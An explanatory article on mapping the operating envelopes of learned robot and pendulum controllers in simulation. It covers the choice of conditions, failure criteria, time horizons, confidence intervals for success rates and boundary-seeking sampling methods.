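# Operating envelopes of learned controllers: mapping them in simulation and judging what they show about deployment

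## What an operating envelope is

The operating envelope of a controller is the set of conditions in which it does its job. A controller is a function that turns observations into actions, and machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy. An autopilot turns measured speed and attitude into movements of the control surfaces, and a walking robot's controller turns joint angles into motor torques. A controller is "learned" when its parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, come from training rather than an engineer's formula.

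When a controller is a short formula, an engineer can often work out from the formula where the controller will stop working. Engineers can't do this by reading a neural network's weights, so they usually run the controller under many conditions and record where it fails. Testing on a real machine is slow and breaks things, so most runs happen in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move. The result is a map, an estimate of success or failure rates across a range of conditions. People cite these maps as reasons to trust a drone, a robot arm or a car outside the simulator. How strong those reasons are depends on how the map's makers chose and sampled the conditions, defined failure and checked the simulator.

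### A rod, a motor and a program

A pendulum with a weak motor illustrates most of the ideas. A rigid rod turns on a pivot, the motor applies a torque at the pivot, and the task is to balance the rod upright. From some angles, the motor is too weak to lift the rod straight up. *Torque-limited simple pendulum* (Wiebe, 2022) describes the task as a benchmark for control algorithms, because the rod has to swing back and forth to build up energy before it can reach the top.

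The best-known software version is Pendulum-v1, from Gymnasium, a library of standard test tasks. According to the official description, Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the controller observes the rod's angular velocity and the sine and cosine of its angle, and applies a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres. The rod starts at a random angle with a random velocity of at most 1 radian per second, and the run stops after 200 steps.

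The physics fits in a line. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum*, a version of the same task, the angular acceleration is

(3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) u,

where θ is the angle from upright, u the torque, g gravity, m the mass and l the length. With the default values g = 10 and m = l = 1 this comes to 15 sin θ + 3u. Every 0.05 seconds the program adds the acceleration times 0.05 to the velocity, caps the velocity at 8 radians per second, and moves the rod by the new velocity times 0.05. So 200 steps are ten seconds of simulated time. The program has no friction, no sensor noise and no delay between observation and torque.

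A rollout is one run of the controller from a start state to the end of the test. During a rollout, the controller and the rod form a closed loop in which the torque moves the rod and the rod's new position determines the next torque. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) write this loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x is the state, π the controller and f the physics. Their π is a neural network whose output is given a small correction, so that the torque is exactly right at the goal, and clamped to the motor's limit.

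Nobody can judge a controller by its outputs one at a time, because in the loop each output affects the next observation. If the torque is slightly too weak at 10 degrees, the rod drifts to 11, where gravity pulls harder and the same shortfall does more harm. A network can therefore drop the rod even if its output is nearly right for every observation.

### The definition

Pendulum-v1 has no built-in test for success or failure. It gives a reward at each step, from about −16.3 at worst to zero when the rod is upright and motionless, but the total reward does not show whether the rod stayed up. Mapping an envelope therefore requires adding a test. A reasonable one for balancing is that the rod never tips past horizontal during the ten seconds and stays within 5 degrees of upright for the last second. This test combines a success criterion with a horizon, the length of time over which the criterion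 applies.

Now take a controller π, a simulator M and a condition x, which is everything the tester fixes or draws before the rollout begins: start angle, start velocity, mass, friction, delay, strength of disturbances. Let p(x) be the probability that a rollout of π in M under x meets the criterion within the horizon. The operating envelope at level α is then

E(α) = { x : p(x) ≥ α }.

A stricter level gives a smaller envelope, so the 99 percent envelope lies inside the 50 percent one. The boundary is the set of conditions where p(x) crosses the chosen level.

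Each start state of the plain pendulum has exactly one future. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) makes the same point about spacecraft once the trained network is part of the equations of motion. In such systems, p(x) is either 0 or 1. Values in between appear when something varies during the rollout, such as sensor noise or gusts, when the controller picks actions at random, or when the tester leaves something out of x.

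A map can hide the edge of an envelope if it leaves out a variable that affects success. Suppose a controller balances every rod lighter than 1.2 kilograms and drops every heavier one, and the tester draws masses evenly between 0.9 and 1.4 kilograms. A map that includes mass as part of the condition shows a sharp edge at 1.2 kilograms, while one that leaves it out shows a success rate of 60 percent everywhere. Both maps are correct, but a user could learn which rods to avoid only from the first.

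A finite number of rollouts can also only estimate the envelope. Evans and Armellin object to random simulation as a safety test because it checks a finite set of points and leaves the states in between unexamined. They add that neural networks are known to fail on inputs that differ imperceptibly from ones they handle well. Assuming that a controller behaves between tested points as it does at them is usually a mild assumption for a smooth hand-written formula, but a stronger one for a network.

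### Three neighbouring ideas

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is a region of speeds and load factors (lift divided by weight), although SKYbrary's *Flight Envelope* (2025) notes that people use the term loosely. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964), requires an airliner's structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on and inside the boundary. A controller's envelope is also a region of combinations of conditions, but the criterion is success at a task rather than structural strength.

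In control theory, the region of attraction is the set of start states from which a system ends up at a given resting point (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*). It is an operating envelope whose only condition is the start state, whose criterion is convergence and whose horizon is infinite. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a region lies inside this set, which no number of rollouts can do.

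The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a vehicle's operational design domain as the operating conditions for which its driving system is specifically designed, such as certain places, times of day, weather or types of road. The manufacturer declares this domain first and then has to show that the vehicle is safe inside it, whereas an operating envelope is found by measurement. According to guidance from the University of York, the domain may need further restrictions if the evidence falls short. A sensible manufacturer therefore declares a domain that lies well inside the measured envelope.

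### What the motor cannot do and what the controller cannot do

A failure on the map can mean that the controller is poor or that the task was impossible. For the pendulum, we can calculate which by hand.

To hold the rod still, the motor has to cancel gravity, so 15 sin θ can be at most 3 × 2 = 6. The limit is therefore sin θ = 0.4, which first occurs at θ of about 23.6 degrees. No controller can hold the rod still between that angle and 156.4 degrees, where the rod hangs close enough to straight down for the motor to hold it again.

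The holding limit depends on the ratio of the motor's greatest torque to gravity's greatest torque. Many textbooks, including Tedrake's, put all the mass at the end of a weightless arm, so gravity's greatest torque is mgl, here 10 newton-metres. The coefficients in PyTorch's code are those of a uniform rod, whose weight acts at its midpoint, so gravity's greatest torque is half as large and the ratio in the Gym task is 0.4. Putting the Gym numbers into the textbook formula gives a holding limit of 11.5 degrees, less than half the true one. Yang and colleagues limited the motor's torque to a third of mgl, which puts the holding limit at 19.5 degrees.

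The edge of the envelope depends on the rod's velocity as well as its angle, so the holding limit alone does not define it. A rod at 35 degrees that is already swinging towards upright at 1 radian per second will reach upright if the motor helps, but a rod that passes through upright too fast cannot be stopped. An energy argument gives the maximum speed at upright. Under full braking torque the acceleration is 15 sin θ − 6, and the quantity ½ω² + 15 cos θ + 6θ stays constant, with ω the angular velocity and θ in radians. The rod must stop before 23.6 degrees, since beyond that angle gravity overcomes the motor. Setting ω to zero there and solving for the velocity at θ = 0 gives about 1.56 radians per second. Above that speed every controller fails the balancing test, because the rod will tip past horizontal even under full braking.

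The physical limit is the set of conditions in which at least one controller could succeed. Only failures inside it are evidence against a controller. The limit on one condition can also depend on another. If the mass doubles and the motor stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the holding limit to 11.5 degrees. A map over mass would then show failures for heavy rods starting at rest at 15 degrees. A reader might blame the network for handling unfamiliar masses badly, even though no network could have done better.

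Experiments by Gross, Maywald and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, show the opposite case, where the machine is capable and the controller is not. Instead of a learned controller, they used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard formula that sets the torque in proportion to the angle and velocity errors. They limited the torque to half the maximum that gravity exerts on the pendulum. If the rod started at rest, hanging straight down, such a regulator would push at full torque in one direction, and the rod would settle about 30 degrees from the bottom. Gross and colleagues then added a second rule that pumps energy into the swing and hands over to the regulator near the top. With the same motor and torque limit, the real pendulum swung up from hanging and balanced.

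A short calculation gives the physical limit for the pendulum, but nobody knows the limit for a legged robot on gravel. The best available substitute is usually the set of conditions that at least one of several good controllers can handle. This is a weaker standard because all of them may fail in conditions that a better controller could handle.

### Why "works in simulation" is incomplete

Biologists call an experiment in a dish "in vitro" and one in a living body "in vivo". By analogy, an in vitro test of a controller takes place in a simulated or simplified setting. IFLScience's *In Vivo vs In Vitro* points out that in a dish researchers can change one variable at a time without other systems interfering, and simulation appeals for the same reason. The article adds that drugs which do well in a dish often disappoint in the body. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) reason similarly about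 AI sandboxes, their term for controlled test environments. In their account, evidence from a sandbox supports only a bounded claim about deployment, and the separate kinds of evidence combine by a weakest-link rule.

To see what the bounds are, it helps to change one thing at a time and watch the verdict change.

GitHub's *pendulum_step_numba.py* contains the same pendulum with g = 9.81 instead of 10, which moves the holding limit only slightly, from 23.6 to 24.1 degrees. The time step has a larger effect. The figure of 1.56 radians per second holds for continuous motion, but PyTorch's program updates the velocity before it moves the rod, so braking takes effect slightly early. With its 0.05-second steps, full braking still stops a rod that leaves upright at 1.7 radians per second. A controller could therefore pass in the simulator from a start where recovery is impossible under the underlying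 equations, even if the simulator has no bug in the usual sense.

The criterion can matter more than either. Tedrake analyses a controller that steers the pendulum's energy to the amount it has when balanced at the top. The controller brings the rod upright from almost any start but does not keep it there, and a small push can send the rod all the way round before it returns. Its envelope therefore includes almost every starting state if the criterion is reaching upright, but almost none if the criterion is staying upright.

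The success criterion also includes a time horizon and a tolerance. Gross and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated rollouts for each set of parameters, with start angles covering the full circle and velocities up to 10 radians per second in either direction. Since a simulation can't run forever, they counted a start as successful if the rod had converged to upright within five digits after ten seconds. In 570 runs on the real pendulum, the successful region looked much like the simulated one, which is good evidence that their equations suited that machine. But in the swing-up run the rod came to rest slightly off upright, probably because of friction, which the simulation included only in part. That run would fail the five-digit rule, even though anyone would call the rod balanced.

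Antonakis and Kraïem, in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, explain that engineers struggle to model how aircraft fly outside the normal regime, because experiments there are often unsafe and a model fitted to normal flight extrapolates badly. The edge of a failure map lies in those conditions, so the simulator may be most accurate in the middle of the envelope, where no one doubted that the controller would work.

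Even if a controller succeeds in twenty out of twenty rollouts, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 86 percent.

A complete claim therefore specifies the controller, the simulator, the conditions, the criterion and the confidence. For the pendulum, it might be: this network, with these weights, in PyTorch's pendulum with g = 10 and steps of 0.05 seconds, starting at rest within 15 degrees of upright with a mass between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms, passes the ten-second balancing test in at least 95 percent of rollouts, at 95 percent confidence. If the tester draws starts and masses uniformly at random from those ranges, 59 successes in 59 rollouts are enough to support the claim. But the claim is about the average over the ranges, so it could be true even if the network failed every time in some small corner, such as the heaviest rods at the widest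 angles. That corner would be outside the envelope.

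## Choosing the conditions to vary and the test for failure

Any condition that a tester doesn't vary usually stays at one value, often the simulator's default, and the map holds only for that value. Mapping therefore starts with listing what could differ between runs and deciding how far to vary each item.

### Start states

*Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) trained pendulum controllers from a single start, with the rod hanging at rest, and then tested them from starts across the whole state space. The neural networks could perform much worse even when the start changed only slightly. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found the same weakness in the standard benchmarks, where training and testing covered such a narrow range that the resulting controllers were "trajectory-centric", good along one path and poor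 elsewhere.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured how a wider range of starting poses affects simulated walkers. Each joint normally starts within 0.1 radians of zero, and the researchers widened this to a chosen fraction of the joint's full range. At half the range, a two-legged walker trained on narrow starts earned a mean reward of 199, while one trained on the wide starts earned 1,792. At the full range, the scores were about 10 and 585. Training on narrow starts made little difference for a simulated "half-cheetah" (2,118 against 2,002), probably because it comes to rest in much the same pose wherever it starts.

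Joint limits are an obvious outer bound for start states, but the widest starts may include poses from which no controller could walk. A walker can therefore fail because the task is harder or because its training was too narrow, and the walker trained on wide starts helps to separate the two causes. Its score fell from 2,459 on the original task to 1,792 at half the range, so the wider task is harder even with matching training. The walker with narrow training scored 199 at half the range, and the drop from 1,792 to 199 comes from that training.

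### Physical parameters and disturbances

Researchers usually vary physical parameters over a range around a nominal value. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) did this during training for the masses, joint stiffness, damping and actuator hysteresis of a soft four-legged robot. A tester can base the width of each range on how accurately the quantity has been measured and how much it differs between copies of the machine. The test range should also extend past the training range, because the controller may not fail anywhere inside it, and the map would then show no boundary.

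A map can easily omit a condition that matters. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs with friction coefficients from 1.0 to 3.0, up to half a kilogram added or removed, and pushes of up to 0.2 metres per second. They left rotor inertia, the resistance of the motor's spinning part to changes in speed, at the training simulator's default of zero. A rotor inertia of zero causes failure in MuJoCo, a second simulator. A map of friction, mass and pushes made only in the first simulator would not have revealed this failure.

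With rotor inertia at 0.002 or 0.005, none of the reported rollouts failed, even at a friction of 0.4 and a push of 0.3, both outside the training range. These rollouts therefore don't show where the controller starts to fail. D'Elia and colleagues also changed only one condition at a time, so they didn't test a slippery floor combined with a heavy load.

The tester has to decide the size and timing of disturbances and the rule for choosing them. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by whether they enter the control loop through the observation, the action or the environment. In random mode, the program draws noise from a bell curve or from between two bounds. In adversarial mode, an opposing algorithm searches a prescribed set for the most harmful value. Random noise gives a success rate, while an adversary tests something closer to the worst case. The adversarial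 result means little unless the tester reports the size of the set. The program can apply a disturbance at every step, once per run or at chosen intervals.

### Sensing, delay and the simulator's settings

In simulation, controllers typically train on exact joint angles, velocities and body positions. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), controllers trained this way become brittle on real robots, where estimation errors and delays disturb the timing of the gait. The sensor's known error gives a starting range for the noise to add to the simulated measurements.

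Delay is best judged against how fast the machine falls. Near upright and without torque, the pendulum's angle obeys roughly θ″ = 15θ, so a small lean grows like e^(√15 t). It increases by about 21 percent in one 0.05-second step and doubles in 0.18 seconds. With a four-step delay, the lean may therefore have more than doubled between the measurement and the controller's response.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) connected the controller to the simulator through separate software running at 1,000 cycles per second, so messages arrived out of step with the physics. The training had not allowed for this, but the robot still climbed unfamiliar stairs. This is an easy way to include realistic delay, but it tests only one delay pattern.

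The conditions to vary also include the simulator's own settings. The time step and the integration method (the rule for computing the next state from the current one) affect stability, energy and contact with the ground. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, retrained a simulated humanoid with a coarser physics step but the same number of control decisions per second. Joint acceleration, their measure of jerkiness, rose nearly fivefold across three training runs. They explain that the usual setup divides each step into five smaller ones, which averages out the spikes when a foot hits the ground.

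Fu and colleagues retrained the controller, so their result mixes the time step's effect on learning with its effect on measurement. A tester can isolate the effect on measurement by keeping a trained controller fixed, then repeatedly halving the time step and rerunning the same conditions until the envelope's boundary stops moving.

### What counts as failure

Reinforcement-learning papers often report the mean return, the total reward per run averaged over many runs. This is a poor criterion for an envelope because controllers that fail in very different ways can have similar mean returns. At each step, Pendulum-v1 subtracts θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u² from the reward, where θ is the rod's angle from upright in radians, ω is its angular velocity and u is the applied torque. A controller that holds the rod 20 degrees from upright in every run loses about 25 points over 200 steps. A controller that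 balances the rod perfectly in 79 runs and leaves it hanging in the 80th also loses about 25 points per run on average. Under the balancing test, which requires the rod to finish within 5 degrees of upright, the first controller never succeeds and the second succeeds in 99 percent of runs.

A success rate avoids this problem but depends on thresholds, and a threshold set for one robot doesn't always suit another. Fu and colleagues' humanoid earned a bonus for staying up as long as its torso was at least 1.1 metres high. They copied the rule to the Unitree G1, whose standing height in their setup is 0.793 metres, so the bonus never triggered. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) used a relative height threshold instead. A walking robot succeeds if it avoids early termination, stops within 0.3 metres of the target and ends above 70 percent of its starting height. The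 height condition excludes robots that arrive crouched or mid-fall, although on rough ground the final height also depends on where the robot stops.

Time to failure distinguishes a controller that lets the robot fall after one second from one that keeps it up for fifteen. The fault-tolerance researchers recorded survival time, up to a cap of 20 seconds, and how closely the robot followed its commands. Both measures are needed because a robot can stay up and still follow commands poorly. D'Elia and colleagues' robot stayed up in both simulators, but its squared error in following turning commands was 1.8 to 3.2 times larger in MuJoCo than in the other simulator.

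Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes a graded alternative called robustness, which measures how close a run came to breaking the specification. A rod that tipped to 88 degrees and recovered passes the same test as one that never tipped beyond 10 degrees, but by a much smaller margin.

A worst-case criterion judges a controller by its worst run. It suits tasks where a single failure is unacceptable. Adding runs can worsen the result but never improve it, so a fair comparison between two controllers uses the same number of runs, preferably from the same starting states. Requiring the controller to settle at the target is stricter than requiring it only to reach the target. The energy-based pendulum controller, for example, swung the pendulum up from almost any starting state but did not keep it upright.

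### How an average hides failure

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) examines a task small enough to test completely. An agent moves one square at a time on an 8-by-8 grid towards a goal square and earns a reward only on arrival. Dash trained 20 networks with different random seeds and tested each on all 4,032 pairs of start and goal squares. The mean success rate was 44 percent, but individual networks ranged from 26 to 67 percent.

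To see where the failures came from, Dash drew an arrow from each square to the square where the controller would move next. This is called a functional graph because each square has exactly one outgoing arrow. Every path eventually revisits a square, so it ends in a loop or at a fixed square. That endpoint is an attractor, and the squares that lead to it are its basin. If the controller works, the goal is the only attractor. Otherwise, some starts lead to a wrong square or a loop, where the agent stays forever.

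Dash classified 7,760 of these graphs, one per network and goal, from five settings that included a larger grid and one with walls. In 54.1 percent of them, a single wrong attractor captured at least half of the squares and more than the goal did. Success in that group averaged 7 percent. In another 17.4 percent, the goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the grid and success averaged 94 percent. The success rate across all the graphs is about 29 percent, which is not typical of either group.

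The squares next to the goal also provide a warning sign that takes little computation to check. If none of them has an arrow into the goal, no outside start can ever reach it. In the main setting, Dash flagged every goal that half or fewer of its neighbours pointed to. Of the flagged goals, 92 percent had success rates below 25 percent, and the rule caught 93 percent of all goals with success rates that low. However, the networks were small and were trained for only 500 episodes on tiny deterministic grids. A robot has too many states to test every one, so the percentages won't carry over, but a robot can also settle into the wrong posture or a repeating stumble.

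### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise

Some researchers train a network to copy an optimal controller and then check its outputs on new data. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, tested whether this check predicts how well the network controls the system. They used an unstable fluid-like equation with 64 state variables and two control inputs. They measured each network's accuracy on 66,060 points from 400 optimal runs, then simulated it from the same 100 starting states at the edge of the training region and recorded the worst final state.

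More accurate networks were more stable on average, but some very accurate ones still failed to stabilise the system. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues then built networks around a linear-quadratic regulator, with a correction that makes the target an exact resting point. Every network of the two new designs, including those with low accuracy, stabilised the system from all 100 starts.

A simplified calculation explains why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the controller's error adds a deviation ε at every step, and the closed loop multiplies the existing deviation by a. After H steps the total is

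ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)) = ε(a^H − 1)/(a − 1).

With a = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. With a = 1.2, roughly the pendulum's growth per step when nothing corrects it, the total is 187ε after 20 steps and about 7,300ε after 40. The factor a depends on how the controller's output changes with the state, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also proved a partial guarantee. Let δ be the network's largest error anywhere in a region around the target. If δ is below a limit that depends on the system, runs that start close enough to the target end up within a distance of it proportional to δ and stay there. But the mean error does not bound δ, and the largest error in a test sample can be smaller than δ because larger errors may occur between the sampled points.

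Errors can compound even in a machine that is stable by itself. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed stable systems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in the loop than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof uses two machines that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own machine but would destabilise the other, so a close imitation is dangerous on one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no command eventually did better than every learned controller.

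This is a worst-case result, and Simchowitz and colleagues give exceptions. Ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, and committing to several actions at a time can also prevent the growth. A tester can't assume that either exception applies without running the controller in closed loop.

### How long to run each test

One of the networks that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues tested followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. A test that stopped at time 10 would have missed the instability. The researchers therefore ran each simulation until the system settled or a large time limit expired.

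The horizon should be much longer than the slowest important failure takes to develop, but no general formula gives that length. Fu and colleagues' humanoid episodes lasted about 1.9 seconds, so their smoothness results cover the first few steps of a walk and provide little evidence about walking for a minute. In Dash's main setting, the limit was 16 moves and the farthest goal was 14 moves away, which left room for one small detour. This limit hardly mattered because nearly all the starts that would ever reach the goal did so in time.

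When disturbances are random, the same controller also succeeds less often over a longer horizon. A controller with a 1 percent chance of falling in each second survives ten seconds about 90 percent of the time and a minute about 55 percent of the time. Reporting the survival rate at several durations lets readers pick the one that matches their use.

### Testing in states the controller reaches

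Nakamura-Zimmerer's accuracy data came from optimal runs, but an imperfect network soon leaves the optimal path, so its errors matter in the states it actually visits, including bad ones. Li found a similar problem when predicting how a walking robot responds to commands. A model fitted only to high-quality stretches of walking predicted sideways movement worse than guessing the average, because those stretches contained too few stumbles.

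In the main study, Li audited two walking policies with frozen weights, one for the Go2 quadruped and one for the H1 humanoid. Li asked whether a learned add-on that adjusts the robot's speed and direction commands would save enough mechanical work to be worth deploying. Li collected states while the robots followed plain "direct" commands and, for the Go2, also under a hand-designed adapter and under a planner that looks several steps ahead. Each set had 20 independent clusters of 48 states. The simulator replayed seven alternatives from every state: the direct command, two slower versions, and small changes of heading or turning rate.

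A learned selector then chose among the seven commands. Li compared it with the best single fixed command and with a random mixture that used each command as often as the selector did. The comparison with the mixture shows whether the selector matches commands to situations or merely slows the robot down more often. Li fixed the decision rule in advance. A "Go" required the lower confidence bounds on both savings to exceed 1 percent and the upper bound on violations (lost successes or excessive delays) to be at most 5 percent. The verdict was "No-Go" if the interval for any of the three lay wholly on the wrong side of its threshold, and "Abstain" otherwise.

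| States collected under | Saving over best fixed command | Saving over random mixture | Violations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, direct commands | 0.60% (−0.18 to 1.22) | 0.53% (−0.30 to 0.78) | 2.08% (0.83 to 5.49) | No-Go |
| Go2, hand-designed adapter | 1.34% (0.63 to 2.03) | 0.82% (0.09 to 1.28) | 3.96% (1.78 to 6.25) | Abstain |
| Go2, planner | 0.70% (−0.08 to 1.73) | 0.64% (−0.07 to 1.20) | 3.33% (1.19 to 5.73) | Abstain |
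| H1, direct commands | −0.35% (−0.81 to 0.71) | 0.12% (−0.19 to 0.67) | 1.67% (0.00 to 2.68) | No-Go |

The verdict for the same quadruped and policy changed depending on which states were included in the test, though the intervals overlap and the true savings may be similar. For the humanoid, Li first ran a small pilot using states from randomly initialised stand-ins for the add-on's models. Li excluded that pilot and collected new states under direct commands because the pilot states didn't represent how the robot would behave in use.

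A rule this strict might never return "Go", so Li also ran it on synthetic data in which the right command saved 20 percent of the work, and there it did return "Go". For the adapter's states, Li estimated that about 97 clusters would be enough to settle the question of violations. More data alone would probably not produce a "Go", because the estimated saving over the random mixture was 0.82 percent, which is below the threshold.

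## Sampling the conditions and locating the boundary

After choosing the conditions, their ranges and the test for failure, the tester must decide which combinations to run. Each condition is an axis and each combination is a point. With more than a few axes, even a fast simulator can cover only a tiny share of the points.

### Grids, random draws and Latin hypercubes

The simplest design is a grid, in which the tester picks a few values on each axis and runs every combination. Grids work well with one or two axes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested learned controllers on a grid of sensor noise against actuator noise, so the results can be mapped on a single page.

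The number of grid cells multiplies with every added axis. With ten values per axis, two axes make 100 cells and eight make 100 million. At one rollout per second, running each of the 100 million cells once would take more than three years. A limit of 10,000 rollouts allows only three values on each of eight axes, since 3⁸ is 6,561 and 4⁸ is 65,536. Three values of mass are too few to locate the mass at which a controller starts to fail.

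A grid also repeats the same few values of each condition. If mass is the only condition that matters, the 6,561 rollouts test just three masses, 2,187 times each. The same number of random draws would test 6,561 different masses. With random draws, the fraction of successes also estimates the average success rate over the ranges, however many axes there are. But random points clump. If a tester divides an axis into 100 equal slices and makes 100 random draws, about 37 slices will get none.

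Latin hypercube sampling prevents samples from clumping along any one axis. For 100 rollouts, the tester cuts every axis into 100 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. The tester then shuffles each axis's values separately and matches the lists by position to get 100 conditions. Every slice of every axis then has exactly one rollout, but most combinations of slices have none. Cutting eight axes into just four parts each gives 65,536 combinations, so 10,000 rollouts leave at least 55,536 of them untested. A controller that fails only when the object is heavy, slippery and badly placed could pass every rollout.

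### Confidence intervals for a success rate

Suppose a controller succeeds in 10 of 10 rollouts. The usual textbook formula, called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With ten successes p̂ is 1, so the interval has zero width and the formula implies that the controller never fails. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval is unreliable much more widely than textbooks admit. For small samples they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. Its endpoints are

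(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for ten trials. Ten successes give an interval from 72 to 100 percent, eight give 49 to 94 percent, and five give 24 to 76 percent. Ten trials are therefore too few for most comparisons. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per controller.

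GS and colleagues use the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as it promises at every sample size. For a run of clean results, its upper bound on the failure rate takes one line to derive. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent rollouts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, we can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest remaining failure rate is

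1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent after 100 rollouts without a failure and 1 percent after 299. A bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. A tester who planned to allow one failure needs 473 rollouts, rather than 299, to support a 1 percent bound.

The formula puts all the 5 percent risk of error on one side. For 20 successes in 20 rollouts, it gives a success rate of at least 86 percent. *Physical AI* reports 83.2 percent because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5 percent at each end. Both are correct, but a reader needs to know which convention the tester used.

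All these formulas assume independent rollouts. GS and colleagues draw a new start state and new noise for each one. In a simulator without randomness, running one condition 299 times produces the same result 299 times. Rollouts can also be dependent in less obvious ways. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, the sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects tested. Trying to grasp ten objects 50 times each gives 500 rollouts, but only ten independent results if each object is either grasped every time or never.

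The tester also has to fix the number of rollouts in advance or use a method designed for stopping early. A tester who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 299 consecutive successes from almost any decent controller.

A confidence interval can't correct a faulty success test. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a benchmark with 200 scenes, five of which register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the controller has done anything meaningful. A controller that never moves would therefore score 2.5 percent. The Wilson interval for five successes in 200 scenes is 1.1 to 5.7 percent, which excludes the true success rate of zero. The researchers removed the five scenes and checked every remaining success by watching the recording.

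A map needs an interval in every cell, so a large grid again requires too many rollouts. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 5 percent takes 59 runs without a failure. That is a manageable 5,900 rollouts for 100 cells, but 5.9 billion for 100 million cells. Among 95 percent intervals for 100 cells, about five can miss the true rate by chance, so a cell with a strange result is worth rerunning with new draws before trying to explain it.

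### Concentrating runs near the boundary

Uniform designs use many rollouts on conditions where the result is almost certain. The controller in the earlier example balances every rod lighter than 1.2 kilograms and drops every heavier one. A tester who knows only that the edge lies between 0.9 and 1.4 kilograms can test the middle value, keep the half that contains the edge, and repeat. This locates the edge to within a gram after nine rollouts, while an evenly spaced search would need about 500.

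Halving an interval works along a single line that crosses the boundary once, and random outcomes can send the search into the wrong half. Level-set estimation handles many axes and noisy results. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines the task as sorting every point by whether an unknown function is above or below a threshold, with as few evaluations as possible. For an operating envelope, the function is the success rate p(x) and the threshold is α.

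The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested conditions from the results at similar ones. For each condition x it gives a best guess m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which grows with distance from the tested points. The best guess is

m(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

Here y holds the results so far, k measures how similar x is to each tested condition, K measures how similar the tested conditions are to each other, and σ² is the noise variance of a single result. Similarity usually falls off smoothly with distance, at a rate fitted to the data separately for each axis. If the success rate hardly changes with table height, for example, the model uses results from different heights almost interchangeably.

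The tester starts with some random rollouts and fits the model. A rule then picks the next condition, the tester runs it, and the model is ready for another fit. One well-known rule, the "straddle", picks the condition with the largest value of

−|m(x) − h| + 1.96 s(x),

where h is the threshold on the model's scale. The first term favours conditions near the estimated boundary and the second favours conditions the model knows little about. Suppose one candidate sits exactly on the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another sits 0.3 above it with a standard deviation of 0.3. They score about 0.20 and 0.29, so the tester runs the second.

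Pass-or-fail results require an extra step because the predicted success rate must stay between 0 and 1. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) convert the model's output f to a probability using the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, so that p(x) = Φ(f(x)). The 50 percent boundary is then where f = 0, and the 95 percent boundary is where f ≈ 1.645.

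*An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) sorts candidate points into an upper set, a lower set and an undetermined set. Mapping the three sets in different colours shows where the tester is still uncertain, which a single boundary line would hide.

### How much adaptive sampling saves

Letham and colleagues compared several rules with a quasi-random sequence, which places new points in the gaps left by earlier ones. They used artificial test functions, mostly modelled on experiments in human perception, and repeated each comparison 280 times. Every boundary-seeking rule clearly beat the quasi-random points with two axes, but the straddle did worse than them with eight.

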